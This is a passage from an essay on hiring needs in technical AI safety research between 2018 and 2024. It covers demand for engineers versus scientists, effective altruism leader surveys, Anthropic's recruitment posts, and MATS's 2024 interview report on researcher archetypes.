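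His ranking of the two roles is harder to check, but it fits his own career. He had left his PhD at Stanford partly because he had no vision of his own for useful safety research. At OpenAI he could "piggyback on other people's thinking" and help with an existing agenda. A scientist with a testable idea could therefore create work for several engineers who could not have come up with the agenda together.

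The shortage of engineers also looked easier to fix, because Olsson guessed that most software developers could retrain if they had the time and money. But not everyone who could do the work would want it. A couple of good software engineers did trials with OpenAI's safety team and decided that machine learning was too frustrating, and one of them went to MIRI.

Olsson was less willing to rank the roles, saying that people who set new agendas and people who advance existing ones were valuable in different ways. Her own team at Google Brain had plenty more work that newcomers could do, but its experienced members were already spending as much time as they wanted to on training others. More engineers would have done little for the team until somebody had time to teach them. From talking to Amodei, she gathered that OpenAI also needed people who could manage projects.

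### Who else was hiring engineers

By November 2018, several other organisations had openings for engineers, which Olsson listed in her guide for 80,000 Hours. MIRI, though known for mathematics, wanted software engineers and didn't require experience in machine learning. Olsson didn't know whether or how the engineers' work connected to its theoretical research.

Ought, a small organisation led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, was testing whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into pieces, as amplification required. It was looking for research engineers interested in functional programming, compilers and program analysis. Ziegler believed it had been looking for some time, which could mean that such people were rare or just that few of them had heard of Ought.

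DeepMind was recruiting research engineers for its technical safety team and for a second team that worked on making neural networks robust and mathematically verifying their behaviour. It expected applicants to have experience of machine learning. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley offered engineers visiting posts of one to two years to test alignment ideas on deep reinforcement learning systems. Google's AI division had no safety team but was hiring engineers, some of whom could work on related problems such as security and learning from human feedback.

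So by the end of 2018 an engineer could choose between several employers and quite different kinds of work. The list can't show whether scientists were easier or harder to find, because Olsson wrote it for engineers and left out the openings for scientists.

### What the leaders' surveys measured

Ziegler and many others had come to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of the movement's organisations, most of which did not work on AI. 38 people answered at least some of the questions in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), and 37 responded to the next survey, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In both surveys, leaders picked the skills that their own organisation and the movement as a whole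 needed. The table lists some of these skills and how many people picked each.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning or technical AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Software development | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Web development | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
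| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |

In 2018, machine learning expertise had 30 mentions across the two questions and software development had 6. These categories don't correspond to the two roles, so the counts don't show a shortage of scientists and a surplus of engineers. A leader who wanted an engineer like Ziegler would probably have ticked "machine learning". The software category better describes people who build websites and internal tools. 80,000 Hours noted in 2017 that engineers and web developers had been in significant demand only a year earlier, probably for that kind of work too.

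The number of ticks also did not measure the number of people needed. In 2018 each respondent could choose up to six skills, and a laboratory hoping to hire ten engineers counted for no more than a charity hoping to hire one. OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had one respondent each, so at least 7 of the 11 people who said their own organisation needed machine learning expertise worked somewhere else. The 2017 survey had the same problem, with two respondents from MIRI and one from DeepMind. 80,000 Hours called the DeepMind respondent "a slightly odd inclusion" and kept them because they had recently left another of the organisations.

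80,000 Hours suspected that skills such as software development scored low mainly because the movement already had so many people with them. A larger survey of the movement's members in 2019 supports this. Rethink Charity found that 27% of the 1,206 people who described their skills had at least three years' work experience or graduate study in software engineering, more than in any other field. About 9% had that background in machine learning, and only 13 people had it in technical AI safety, partly because the field was so new that few people anywhere could have worked in it for three years. The survey shows that the movement could have many programmers while OpenAI struggled to find research engineers, because OpenAI's candidates had to write machine learning code in their interviews.

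Rethink Charity also compared people who wanted to work at effective altruist organisations with those who had, and suggested there might be too many candidates with machine learning experience. Most of those organisations did no machine learning research, so the comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI or DeepMind.

### What one more safety researcher was worth

In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked leaders how much Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, should pay to add someone who could get a job in technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million. The 10th percentile was $350,000 and the 90th was $8.2 million.

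The figure suggests that leaders thought safety researchers were very valuable, but it doesn't separate the value of scientists from that of engineers. Ziegler had offers from both OpenAI and MIRI, so he seems to fit the description as well as Christiano does. A mathematician who never runs experiments might fit it too. One respondent may have pictured someone who would start a new line of research, and another a good programmer who would join an existing one.

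80,000 Hours warned that the answers were also difficult to interpret because they depended on what each leader thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed that it would cut that year's spending on similar causes, and others that it would give up its least valuable grants, perhaps decades later. Leaders who agreed on a researcher's value could therefore name very different sums.

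Respondents were also asked what donation would compensate an organisation for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The median answer in 2018 was $3 million for senior staff and $450,000 for junior staff, up from $1 million and $250,000 in 2017. These groups were based on seniority rather than research role, so the senior group included directors of operations and the junior group included events organisers. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the answers and advised readers not to change their views much because of them. In 2019 it clarified what it had meant by "talent gaps" and added a note to both surveys saying that they could mislead anyone who didn't read the clarification.

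Ziegler's few remarks are more useful than either survey for comparing scientists with engineers, because he was talking about those roles. However, he was only one person on one team.

### The 2019 survey

In mid-2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours again surveyed people invited to the annual meeting of the movement's leaders, and received 33 responses. According to Rethink Charity, machine learning and technical AI expertise made up about 7% of the skills that leaders chose, both for their own organisations and for the movement. The 2018 figures work out at about 6% and 11% respectively. It would be rash to conclude that the shortage had eased, because the drop for the movement amounts to fewer than ten answers, the respondents had partly changed, and the list of skills had two new options.

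The choice of invitees also limits what can be learned about AI safety from the survey. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, a Centre staff member explained that the Centre mainly invited people who helped set the movement's direction, rather than those who mostly researched a particular problem. DeepMind and MIRI had one respondent each, and the published list of employers did not include OpenAI.

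The biggest change was in operations, the work of running an organisation day to day, which fell from first place in 2018, based on total mentions across both questions, to sixth in 2019. Management remained near the top. When leaders described in their own words what was holding them back, they most often mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train new people. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better and give them more guidance on what to work on.

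## 2021 and 2022: laboratories say that engineers are what they lack

Two years after the 2019 survey, Jones (2021), an engineer at Anthropic, described a different shortage. He wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that the company was "bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent", presumably meaning engineers who shared its concern about AI's risks. He said Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but a shortage of great engineers limited its safety work. He added that several other safety organisations, which he didn't name, had told him the same.

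### Why GPT-3 created work for engineers

In May 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Jones thought GPT-3 might already have some of the problems people feared in later systems, even if it was not a threat itself. Solving them in GPT-3 could help solve them in its successors. Safety researchers who had only been able to predict what might go wrong could now run experiments on a real model.

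Jones said that the software projects behind those experiments ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code, and that few people in AI safety had learned to work on anything that large before GPT-3. According to Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), engineers' work includes writing the software to run neural networks that are too big to fit on one graphics processor, and reorganising existing code so that colleagues can try new experiments faster.

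In 2018, Ziegler had rebuilt a standard algorithm within days. With the smaller models of that time, a scientist could write a rough version of an experiment and leave an engineer to tidy it up. Jones argued that with large models even the rough version took serious engineering. He mentioned that the GPT-3 paper listed engineers as its first two authors, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol its programs used to call one another.

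If Jones was right, a laboratory could become short of engineers without hiring any more scientists. The invented laboratory in the first section had designs for 6 experiments a month and two engineers, who could run 4, so it needed one more engineer. Suppose it switches to large models and each engineer can now run only 1 experiment a month. It would then complete only 2 and would need four more engineers to keep up with the same scientists.

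### The pull request test

Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in it. A library is code that other programmers build on, such as PyTorch, which many researchers use to train neural networks. To change a library, a programmer edits a copy of the code and submits a pull request, which is a request for the library's maintainers to merge the changes into the official version. The maintainers review the changes and may ask for corrections first. A substantial pull request therefore requires understanding a large body of other people's code and improving it without breaking the programs that depend on it.

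According to Jones, this was very close to what his colleagues did all day. He put it more strongly in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, writing that pull requests were "what all our research reduces to".

People could pass the test without having a degree or having submitted a pull request. Many of Anthropic's engineers had experience with numerical software or with distributed systems, in which many computers work together, and many were comfortable reading research papers. But several had at most one of the advantages Jones listed. He required only that they be great software engineers and easy to get on with.

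Jones also believed that many people suited to engineering jobs were applying for research posts instead, because they imagined that researchers came up with the interesting prototypes and handed them to engineers to clean up. Employers then judged them on things they were less good at, and they underperformed. A blog post could fix that part of the shortage with little effort, but Jones gave no figures for how many people had made this mistake. One reader commented that Anthropic had just rejected them for a researcher position, and that they would take the post as the explanation. In mid-2025, Anthropic's careers page was still telling engineers to apply as engineers.

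### What readers objected to

Several commenters on the post had been trying without success to get into the field. One, a self-taught web programmer, had spent four frustrating years looking for a way to work on machine learning or AI safety. The programmer wrote that people in the field kept saying there was an emergency while implying that only "a 99th percentile programmer" able to live in the Bay Area could do anything about it. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, had recently received about 500 applications for a bootcamp with 30 places.

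Location ruled out other people, including an engineer in Ukraine and a parent who could only work remotely and part time. Jones said that Anthropic expected staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in San Francisco. He admitted that this lost the company some talent, but it had so far thought the benefits to its culture were worth it. Anthropic could therefore have eased its shortage by relaxing this requirement.

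Another reader was surprised that engineers were scarce, because most people at effective altruism meetups in the Bay Area and Boston seemed to be software engineers. Jones gave three reasons. Some engineers didn't know that safety laboratories wanted them. Others lacked the right experience, more often in numerical and distributed systems than in machine learning. Finally, Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers".

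That last reason makes the shortage hard to interpret. Almost any occupation, including research scientist, looks scarce to an employer that wants only the best people in it. To show that engineers were scarcer than scientists, Jones would have had to compare how hard it was to fill each kind of post at a similar standard. He didn't say how many vacancies or applicants there were, or how long posts stayed open.

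Readers also disliked the test. One complained that "great" was vague, and that people could be great engineers without being able to change a machine learning library at short notice. Jones replied that he and several other engineers had tried hard to define the word but had lost sight of what they wanted. The skill level they were looking for was hard to specify, and he thought the test described it best. Another reader said that people need to know a library well before they can think of a worthwhile change to it, and suggested that laboratories publish some difficult practice problems.

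In the second half of the test, Jones asked people he met for their thoughts on AI and the future. A reader warned that this would favour people who talk well, and that candidates would now rehearse their answers. Jones said he meant the question only for engineers to ask themselves. When someone asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, the answer was yes, though such a person might not want to join. *AI safety researcher career review*, an earlier guide from 80,000 Hours, suggests that engineers who care about safety will be more motivated and will prioritise better because they understand what the research is for.

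### What other laboratories said

Jones was also advertising a job. In his message to the mailing list, he called his post "a long-form pitch for the role" and linked to the vacancy. Employers have a reason to tell recruits that they are needed, so it matters whether other laboratories, which had no reason to promote Anthropic's vacancies, said the same thing.

OpenAI's safety team had described similar work a year earlier. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, Christiano (2020) wrote that about 60% of the team's effort went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate, such as summarising texts that human trainers had no time to read. Weaker models, each reading a shorter passage, would help oversee stronger ones. He thought the idea was "conceptually straightforward" but a significant engineering challenge. The team also needed software to pass work to about 70 people,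 combine their answers with a language model's and check the quality of the results. Between one and three people maintained most of the team's code.

All of this supports Jones's account of the work, but Christiano said the team was "bottlenecked by excellent researchers and engineers", without saying that engineers were scarcer. The team was recruiting both. It had seven members and planned to hire only one or two more in the coming months, although Christiano hoped to hire more if the candidates were strong enough.

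In October 2021, a month before Jones's post, Buck Shlegeris (2021) invited questions about Redwood in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. Redwood had ten staff and tried to make theoretical ideas about alignment work in practice. Asked what its biggest obstacles would be over the next five years, it first mentioned the difficulty of hiring people who were good at some combination of leading machine learning projects, carrying them out and working out which alignment problems to attack. It also worried that it might run out of good projects because the theory was not developed enough, a problem that more engineers would not have solved.

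Redwood wanted engineers to build its infrastructure, but its standard seems to have been lower than Anthropic's. It needed people who could build web systems quickly, and it thought that some hobbyists with little professional experience would qualify. That autumn, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) ranked five vacancies by how much Redwood wanted more applications. An operations generalist came first and "Research and Engineering Staff" second, ahead of two managers for its shared office and a sous chef. Because research and engineering shared one entry, the ranking doesn't show which of them Redwood found harder to recruit.

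Ziegler was working at Redwood by then. Three years after joining OpenAI's safety team as an engineer, he was one of the two people Redwood considered to have the most relevant machine learning experience. His career shows that an engineer can gain valuable research experience fairly quickly. But his move to Redwood did not increase the number of engineers in the field.

Jones once checked the backgrounds of Anthropic's 24 technical staff and found that half had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a PhD in machine learning, though Anthropic later hired two people who did. Among the staff without PhDs, computer science was the most common background. So Anthropic had hired plenty of people with research training, and many of them had evidently learned engineering outside their PhDs.

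Jones's argument fits DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team much better than its Alignment Team. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (2022) invited applications from research scientists and research engineers for both. The Scalable Alignment Team, which tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models, also wanted software engineers. The Alignment Team ran many small projects. Some were mainly conceptual, and many of those open to engineers used smaller models that were easier to work with. Rohin Shah, who answered questions about the posts, could imagine hiring a scientist for that team who had done rather badly in the coding interview but reasoned extremely well about concepts.

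DeepMind expected all the posts to be competitive, and Shah said it got so many applications that it had to reject some people without interviewing them. DeepMind did not say that engineers were harder to find than scientists.

DeepMind's hiring post also shows that "engineer" could mean two different things. Its rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, which is close to the preparation Olsson recommended in 2018. Software engineers needed no machine learning experience, but they needed to have written fast code and worked on large codebases with many other people. Jones's pull request test is closer to the standard for software engineers. A programmer who had copied Ziegler's six weeks of study might pass DeepMind's test for research engineers without being the kind of engineer Anthropic lacked.

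An employee of Cohere, a company that builds language models, agreed with Jones most clearly. In a comment on his post, the employee wrote that Cohere was rapidly expanding its safety team and that technical talent of the kind Jones described was one of its major bottlenecks. Jones may well have heard similar things in private from other organisations, but the public statements from OpenAI, Redwood and DeepMind show only that they wanted engineers as well as researchers.

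### 80,000 Hours spreads the message

In its February 2022 note on Olsson's guide, 80,000 Hours also said that the need for software engineers in AI safety seemed even greater than in 2018, and gave Jones's post as an example. That month it published Benjamin Hilton's *Software engineering career review*, which reported a shortage of software engineers in the most advanced AI safety research.

Hilton also argued that an engineer who made experiments slightly more efficient could save a great deal of money, because an experiment on an extremely large network could cost millions of dollars. He cited Chris Olah of Anthropic, who thought that the company's systems researcher could easily improve its efficiency by at least 10%. For a laboratory that spent $10 million a year on experiments, a 10% improvement would be worth about $1 million, twice the $500,000 that Hilton said a successful engineer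 might earn after a few years in the industry. Laboratories also needed engineers to keep results secure, because some findings that help safety research could also help people build dangerous systems. The experts Hilton consulted expected this kind of engineering to remain "a key bottleneck in AI safety research for many years".

Hilton's review is only partly independent of Jones. Hilton thanked him for his help and repeated the pull request test almost unchanged. The note on Olsson's guide also relied on Jones's post, so the three sources are not three independent findings of a shortage. However, Hilton had also spoken to people at other organisations, and many of them reported real difficulty hiring extremely talented software engineers. Some of those organisations did no AI research and wanted engineers for websites or data analysis.

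Low salaries were probably not the main cause, because the leading safety laboratories paid about as much as large technology companies. But engineers who moved could lose money in other ways. An experienced Google engineer and hiring manager, responding to the review, guessed from intuition that somebody who left for a young organisation and returned two years later when it failed would lose about $2 million over a career, through lost shares and slower promotion. A loss like that could explain why an employer might match a senior engineer's salary and still fail to hire them.

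A shortage of excellent engineers is a weak reason for a beginner to start training as one. Rogers-Smith advised people to aim for software engineering only if they already had the skills, could gain them quickly, or thought it was the only thing on his list at which they could become world-class. In a later review, *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours said that strong software engineers could apply immediately to contribute to empirical research, even without a background in machine learning. It said that people who could get into one of the ten best machine learning PhD programmes were on track to lead research.

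At least one reader of Jones's post, who was choosing between the two careers, concluded that research engineers must now be scarcer than research scientists. The reader leaned towards engineering, partly because it seemed easier to enter. Jones had made that comparison for Anthropic and said that several other organisations felt the same. But he was describing a shortage of great engineers who could start soon, and the reader was not yet one of them.

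### Would more engineers make AI more dangerous?

Some people thought that engineers who joined AI companies to reduce the risks might increase them. One of Jones's readers asked why anyone should expect this work to reduce risk on balance, given the argument that OpenAI might have increased it. Another replied that it depended on whether the benefits of the safety research, such as the work on understanding how large models work internally, outweighed any speeding up of the race between companies.

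This objection applies more to engineers than to most scientists. Software that trains a large model 10% more cheaply does so whether the model is for a safety experiment or a product. A better way to measure misalignment is much less useful to somebody who only wants a more capable system. Jones had argued that safety research needed general engineering skill, and the more general a skill is, the more easily a company can use it for something else.

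In its software engineering review, 80,000 Hours accepted that this was a serious risk and said it wasn't sure exactly which projects engineers should avoid. It added, however, that the experts it had spoken to didn't expect most projects outside safety to do harm. But the objectors were worried about a few companies building the most powerful models, whose work could be dangerous even if most projects were harmless.

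Christiano gave a better reply in *Do you still think that people interested in alignment research should apply to work at OpenAI?* (2021). He thought there was a reasonable chance that humanity would fail to control advanced AI because people did a poor job when it mattered, even if the problem was not extremely hard. He therefore wanted AI companies to have strong teams that were already learning to apply the best available methods to the latest models. If the problem needed big new ideas, those teams could help test and adopt them. This is a good reason for an engineer to join a safety team, but a much weaker one for maintaining the software that trains a company's products.

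*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticised 80,000 Hours for blurring this distinction. Its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some seemed to be for lobbyists or supporting engineers. The same piece blamed OpenAI's large models for drawing Google and others into competition and, in its view, Anthropic was heading the same way.

80,000 Hours also put the general question to eleven anonymous experts in *Anonymous advice*, and they disagreed. One thought that both sides had many considerations of similar weight. By May 2024 the organisation had become more worried about the leading companies. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, summed up its view as "it's complicated", because a job there could be a good or bad idea depending on the company and the work.

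Whether or not the objection is right, it can make engineers harder to recruit. It is most likely to put off those who already worry about AI, who were the ones Jones most wanted to hire.

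## 2023 and 2024: demand for people who both design and run experiments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after Andy Jones appealed for engineers, and governments soon began discussing AI's dangers. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked AI safety experts whether the field should treat the next year or two as a sprint. About five of the 19 who replied thought the next few months were an unusually good time to influence policy. Reasons for sprinting included an upcoming AI summit in Britain and the American election. About eight preferred to pace themselves, because they expected the opportunities to last another 5 to 10 years.

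Parts of the field were growing fast. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their answers, hired ten people during 2023 and had 17 members by April 2024. In its *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time posts in this kind of research worldwide. Money was unevenly spread. When Justen and colleagues asked what was going badly in AI safety, the answers included "too much funding". Yet *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024), a report for the MATS research programme by yams (a pseudonym), Carson Jones and colleagues, found that small safety organisations were generally short of money by spring 2024. People who funded independent researchers thought they had plenty of talented applicants.

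The 2023 survey also asked which groups the field should do more to attract. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning. Software engineers were not among the leading groups. The field may already have had plenty of ordinary programmers, as in 2018, so this result doesn't contradict Andy Jones. The sample was small, and Justen and colleagues warned that it represented experts whom the Centre's staff knew well. In written answers about technical research, respondents mentioned wanting both senior researchers and "executors", presumably people who could carry a project through.

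### Thirty-one interviews

MATS wanted to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 people for between half an hour and two hours each. The interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. yams and colleagues concluded that the claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and that even there, skill with people often mattered more than deep insight into research. Most smaller organisations had formed around a founder's vision and already had plenty of ideas to work on.

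All 31 interviewees spoke anonymously, and MATS published a "distilled consensus" instead of individual answers. Anonymity probably made people franker about their own organisations, but readers can't tell how many interviewees worked at frontier labs, whether OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the same things, or how many people disagreed with a given finding. If the 31 were spread evenly across frontier labs, small organisations, growing organisations, universities and funders, each group would have had about six people, or fewer without the policy experts and strategists, and one or two unusual employers could have changed a ranking.

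The synthesis sometimes goes beyond what people told MATS. For example, funders said they would like more proposals on a few established research directions. MATS reasonably inferred that they would prefer a particular type of researcher, but the funders may never have said so. MATS also left governance organisations out of its rankings because it wasn't confident it had enough data on them.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

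MATS described researchers by what they were good at, using three archetypes.

Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and start new agendas. The examples were Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose which ones to run based on their own theory of what could go wrong with AI. Christiano's work on amplification, which gave Ziegler so much to build in 2018, fits this description well. Connectors usually need a long time to absorb other people's models of the problem before they produce anything useful.

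Iterators are strong empirical researchers who design and run experiments quickly, learn from the results and go straight on to the next experiment. MATS's main example was Ethan Perez of Anthropic, whom it praised for prioritizing efficiently and making good use of the time that others lose between tasks. It also named Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. An experienced Iterator predicts how an experiment will turn out and knows what to run next as soon as a computer is free. Beginners may work on something only because they have heard it is useful, and develop research taste as they go.

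Amplifiers know enough about the research to do some of it, but are better at managing people and projects or at communicating. They make other researchers more productive. MATS named no famous amplifiers, but counted its own staff among them.

yams and colleagues warned that few people fit neatly into one archetype and that the differences fade with experience. Olah is a good illustration. They classed him as an Iterator, although he has also done a great deal to set the direction of interpretability research, which sounds like a Connector's work.

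The table shows the top two needs that MATS reported for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations, under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations, 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

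Frontier labs had a large backlog of experiments and of questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background, who could take one of those questions and work out how to answer it. The smallest organisations rarely needed Amplifiers, because the founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves and had little money for more staff. At around 20 staff, founders could no longer do this, and organisations began looking for people to manage researchers and projects. Universities also mostly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the labs or small organisations did, particularly those who could relate today's language models to older ideas in AI.

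In a comment on the report, its lead author wrote that many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". The numbers are rough, but an employer with needs in these proportions could say that it badly needed managers and still plan to hire five times as many researchers.

### Scientists or engineers?

An Iterator does both the scientist's and the engineer's share of an experiment, so someone with either title could be one. Asked about research engineers, the lead author called the engineer's job "a pretty Iterator-specced role" with different technical requirements from a scientist's. Many Connectors would hold the title of research scientist, but so would many Iterators. A shortage of Iterators therefore doesn't show that engineers were still scarcer than scientists.

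The report's closest comparison of the two roles was its finding that small organisations preferred Iterators to machine learning engineers. MATS didn't define machine learning engineers, but presumably meant people who could build and run experiments that someone else had designed. Small organisations did want such people, but they preferred those who could also use the results to decide what to run next.

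A small organisation has good reason for that preference, which the invented laboratory from the first section can illustrate. It has two scientists, who can each design 3 experiments a month, and two engineers, who can each run 2, so it completes 4. Suppose the specialists can't do each other's jobs and the laboratory can afford two more people. Two engineers would bring it to 6 experiments a month, at which point it would run out of designs. One scientist and one engineer would also bring it to 6. Two Iterators who matched the specialists at both jobs would bring it to 7.2, by spending a fifth of their time on design and the rest on running experiments:

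designs = 6 + 3 × 0.4 = 7.2

runs = 4 + 2 × 1.6 = 7.2

People who both design and run experiments would also save the time that scientists spend explaining a design to somebody else. But this assumes that they do both jobs as well as specialists, and people who can are hard to find.

Frontier labs made this even harder by requiring excellent software skills for almost every role. According to yams and colleagues, many developers would risk "drowning" in codebases as large as those of Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Good code also saves work later, because colleagues build on it. So when a lab's safety team asked for Iterators, it meant researchers who could choose the next experiment and also write software as well as a professional engineer.

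A shortage of that kind can exist even when neither skill is rare. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, 200 might be good enough at designing experiments and 200 good enough at software. If the two skills are unrelated, about 40 people have both. If people tend to specialise in one at the expense of the other, as Anthropic's "bimodal" candidates did, there may be only 10. The lab could then reject 190 people who are good at designing experiments and 190 good programmers and still have vacancies.

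### One team's vacancies

Anthropic's adverts for its interpretability team show how close the two roles had become. *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, which seems to date from July 2023, and *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, from some months later, list the same four duties in a different order: developing methods for understanding models, designing and running experiments, building the infrastructure for them, and communicating the results. But scientists needed a strong record of research in any field and some work on interpretability, while engineers needed significant software experience and only had to want to learn about the research.

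In the engineering advert, the team also explained why it was more interested in hiring engineers than ever before. The main obstacle to understanding language models had been superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In October 2023 the team published evidence that sparse autoencoders could separate these concepts in a small model. Anthropic now considered superposition "primarily an engineering challenge", because the next step was to do the same with far larger models.

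By June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had scaled its methods to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (Anthropic, 2024) said that "we need more engineers" to continue. The team then had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers.

One of the team's problems was shuffling its data. A sparse autoencoder learns from records of a model's internal activity, and it can pick up false patterns from their sequence unless they are in random order. At first, the team could shuffle all its data on one graphics processor. When the data outgrew that, the team quickly wrote a program in which many jobs each read the entire dataset and wrote out one share of the shuffled version. Running it took hours, and later days. By the time of the 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion records, or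 100 terabytes of data.

The team eventually switched to a method in which each job reads only its own slice of the data, shuffles it, and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs form a pile that goes at the front of the final order but still needs shuffling, the second files form the next pile, and so on. Each pile is a hundredth of the original size. If the piles are still too big for one machine's memory, the jobs repeat the process on each of them. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle 1,000, so the team's 100 terabytes would take three.

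Anthropic pointed out that none of this was new to computer science. Deciding when to do it was harder. Most research ideas fail, so building the better version at the start would often have wasted effort, and the team preferred to wait until an idea showed promise. For the same reason, members switched between research and engineering, getting a little more out of the existing system, running an experiment, and then going back to the code. An engineer who could write an excellent shuffling program but could not tell which experiments were worth scaling up would have been less useful to them.

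A member of the team disagreed with MATS's ranking for two reasons. First, research engineers seemed more important than the report suggested, since the work on Claude 3 Sonnet would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. Second, the team considered managers its most important vacancy. It would probably need them to grow, and it was struggling to find people who had managed researchers or engineers and also cared about its agenda.

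The lead author didn't think this contradicted the report. One manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, so an employer can consider a manager its most valuable next hire and still need several times as many Iterators. Employers can also promote managers from within. The author also predicted that Anthropic would make its management jobs less demanding if the shortage became severe, as DeepMind had done by separating people management from research leadership. This is a fair answer about how many people employers need, but it leaves open whether MATS's table should have listed the interpretability team as an employer that wanted managers first and engineers second, since a single ranking for all the frontier labs' safety teams can hide such differences.

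### Why few employers wanted Connectors

In 2018, Ziegler expected OpenAI's safety team to have room for people with their own agendas "for a long time". In 2024, few of the organisations that MATS spoke to were interested in hiring Connectors, while many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes.

Small organisations usually already had a Connector, who had often started the organisation to pursue an idea and needed help with it. A second person with a different idea would have competed for the same few staff. Frontier labs had more questions than they could investigate. Independent research was the one area where somebody with a new agenda might have worked alone, but its funders preferred contributions to existing directions over "a profusion of speculative new agendas".

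Employers also doubted the quality of many of the ideas on offer. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people had ideas that weren't. Experienced Connectors could change the whole field, but inexperienced ones tended not to contribute much, and it was extremely difficult to predict who would end up in which group. The most widely accepted way to do so was several weeks of conversation with multiple experts. An employer can judge an Iterator with far less effort, by looking at past papers and code or setting a programming test.

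Several growing organisations also considered personality when hiring managers. They wanted good research taste, but had noticed that people with a strong vision were often less willing to compromise. Because the job required cooperation and existing leaders could supply the vision, the organisations looked for people with good social skills and some knowledge of AI safety.

Connectors had not necessarily become less valuable, and most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced one with a record of influential ideas. Ziegler had said that agenda-setters were harder to replace than engineers, which can be true even when an organisation needs only one agenda-setter. A small laboratory that lost its founder might lose its reason to exist, while losing an Iterator would just mean fewer results that year. But a newcomer who hoped to become a Connector was competing for very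 few posts, and yams and colleagues thought the field might be attracting too many such people for the available jobs and funding.

In response, MATS decided to favour Iterators in admissions, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs, and who could often become Connectors with experience. It also decided to avoid criteria that worked against Amplifiers. It would still admit Connectors, but wanted to treat their time at MATS more like a residency, without putting too much weight on what they produced in the ten-week research phase.

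### Is employers' demand a good guide?

Hiring managers know what their current projects need, which may be quite different from what making advanced AI safe would take. One reader of the report wrote that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The company would say one, and it already has one, but that doesn't show that the economy has enough people who can start companies. The organisations that a new Connector might found didn't exist yet, so MATS couldn't interview them.

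Other critics argued that the whole field might be working on the wrong things. Researchers tend to choose problems on which they can make measurable progress, even if other problems matter more. Visible progress attracts money, which creates jobs, and the people in those jobs then report that they need more staff for the same kind of work. One critic imagined a field of 10,000 interpretability researchers and 10 theorists. Almost all the vacancies, grants and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and most of the field's experts would sincerely call it the most promising direction, whether or not they were right. If they were wrong, a survey of employers wouldn't reveal it, and a training programme based on the survey would make the problem worse by supplying more interpretability researchers.

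This objection is especially serious in AI safety because the field has no agreed way to measure progress toward a solution. In most industries, a company that hires the wrong people eventually loses customers, but a safety team can publish well-received papers for years without anyone knowing whether the work will help with far more capable systems. One critic believed nearly all alignment experts would have admitted, at least a couple of years earlier, that their plans wouldn't work. If so, it seems odd to treat the staffing needs of those plans as those of the whole field. The critic wanted strong newcomers to spend several years on the hardest parts of the problem, with funding that didn't depend on quick results, and worried that reports like this one discouraged them from doing so.

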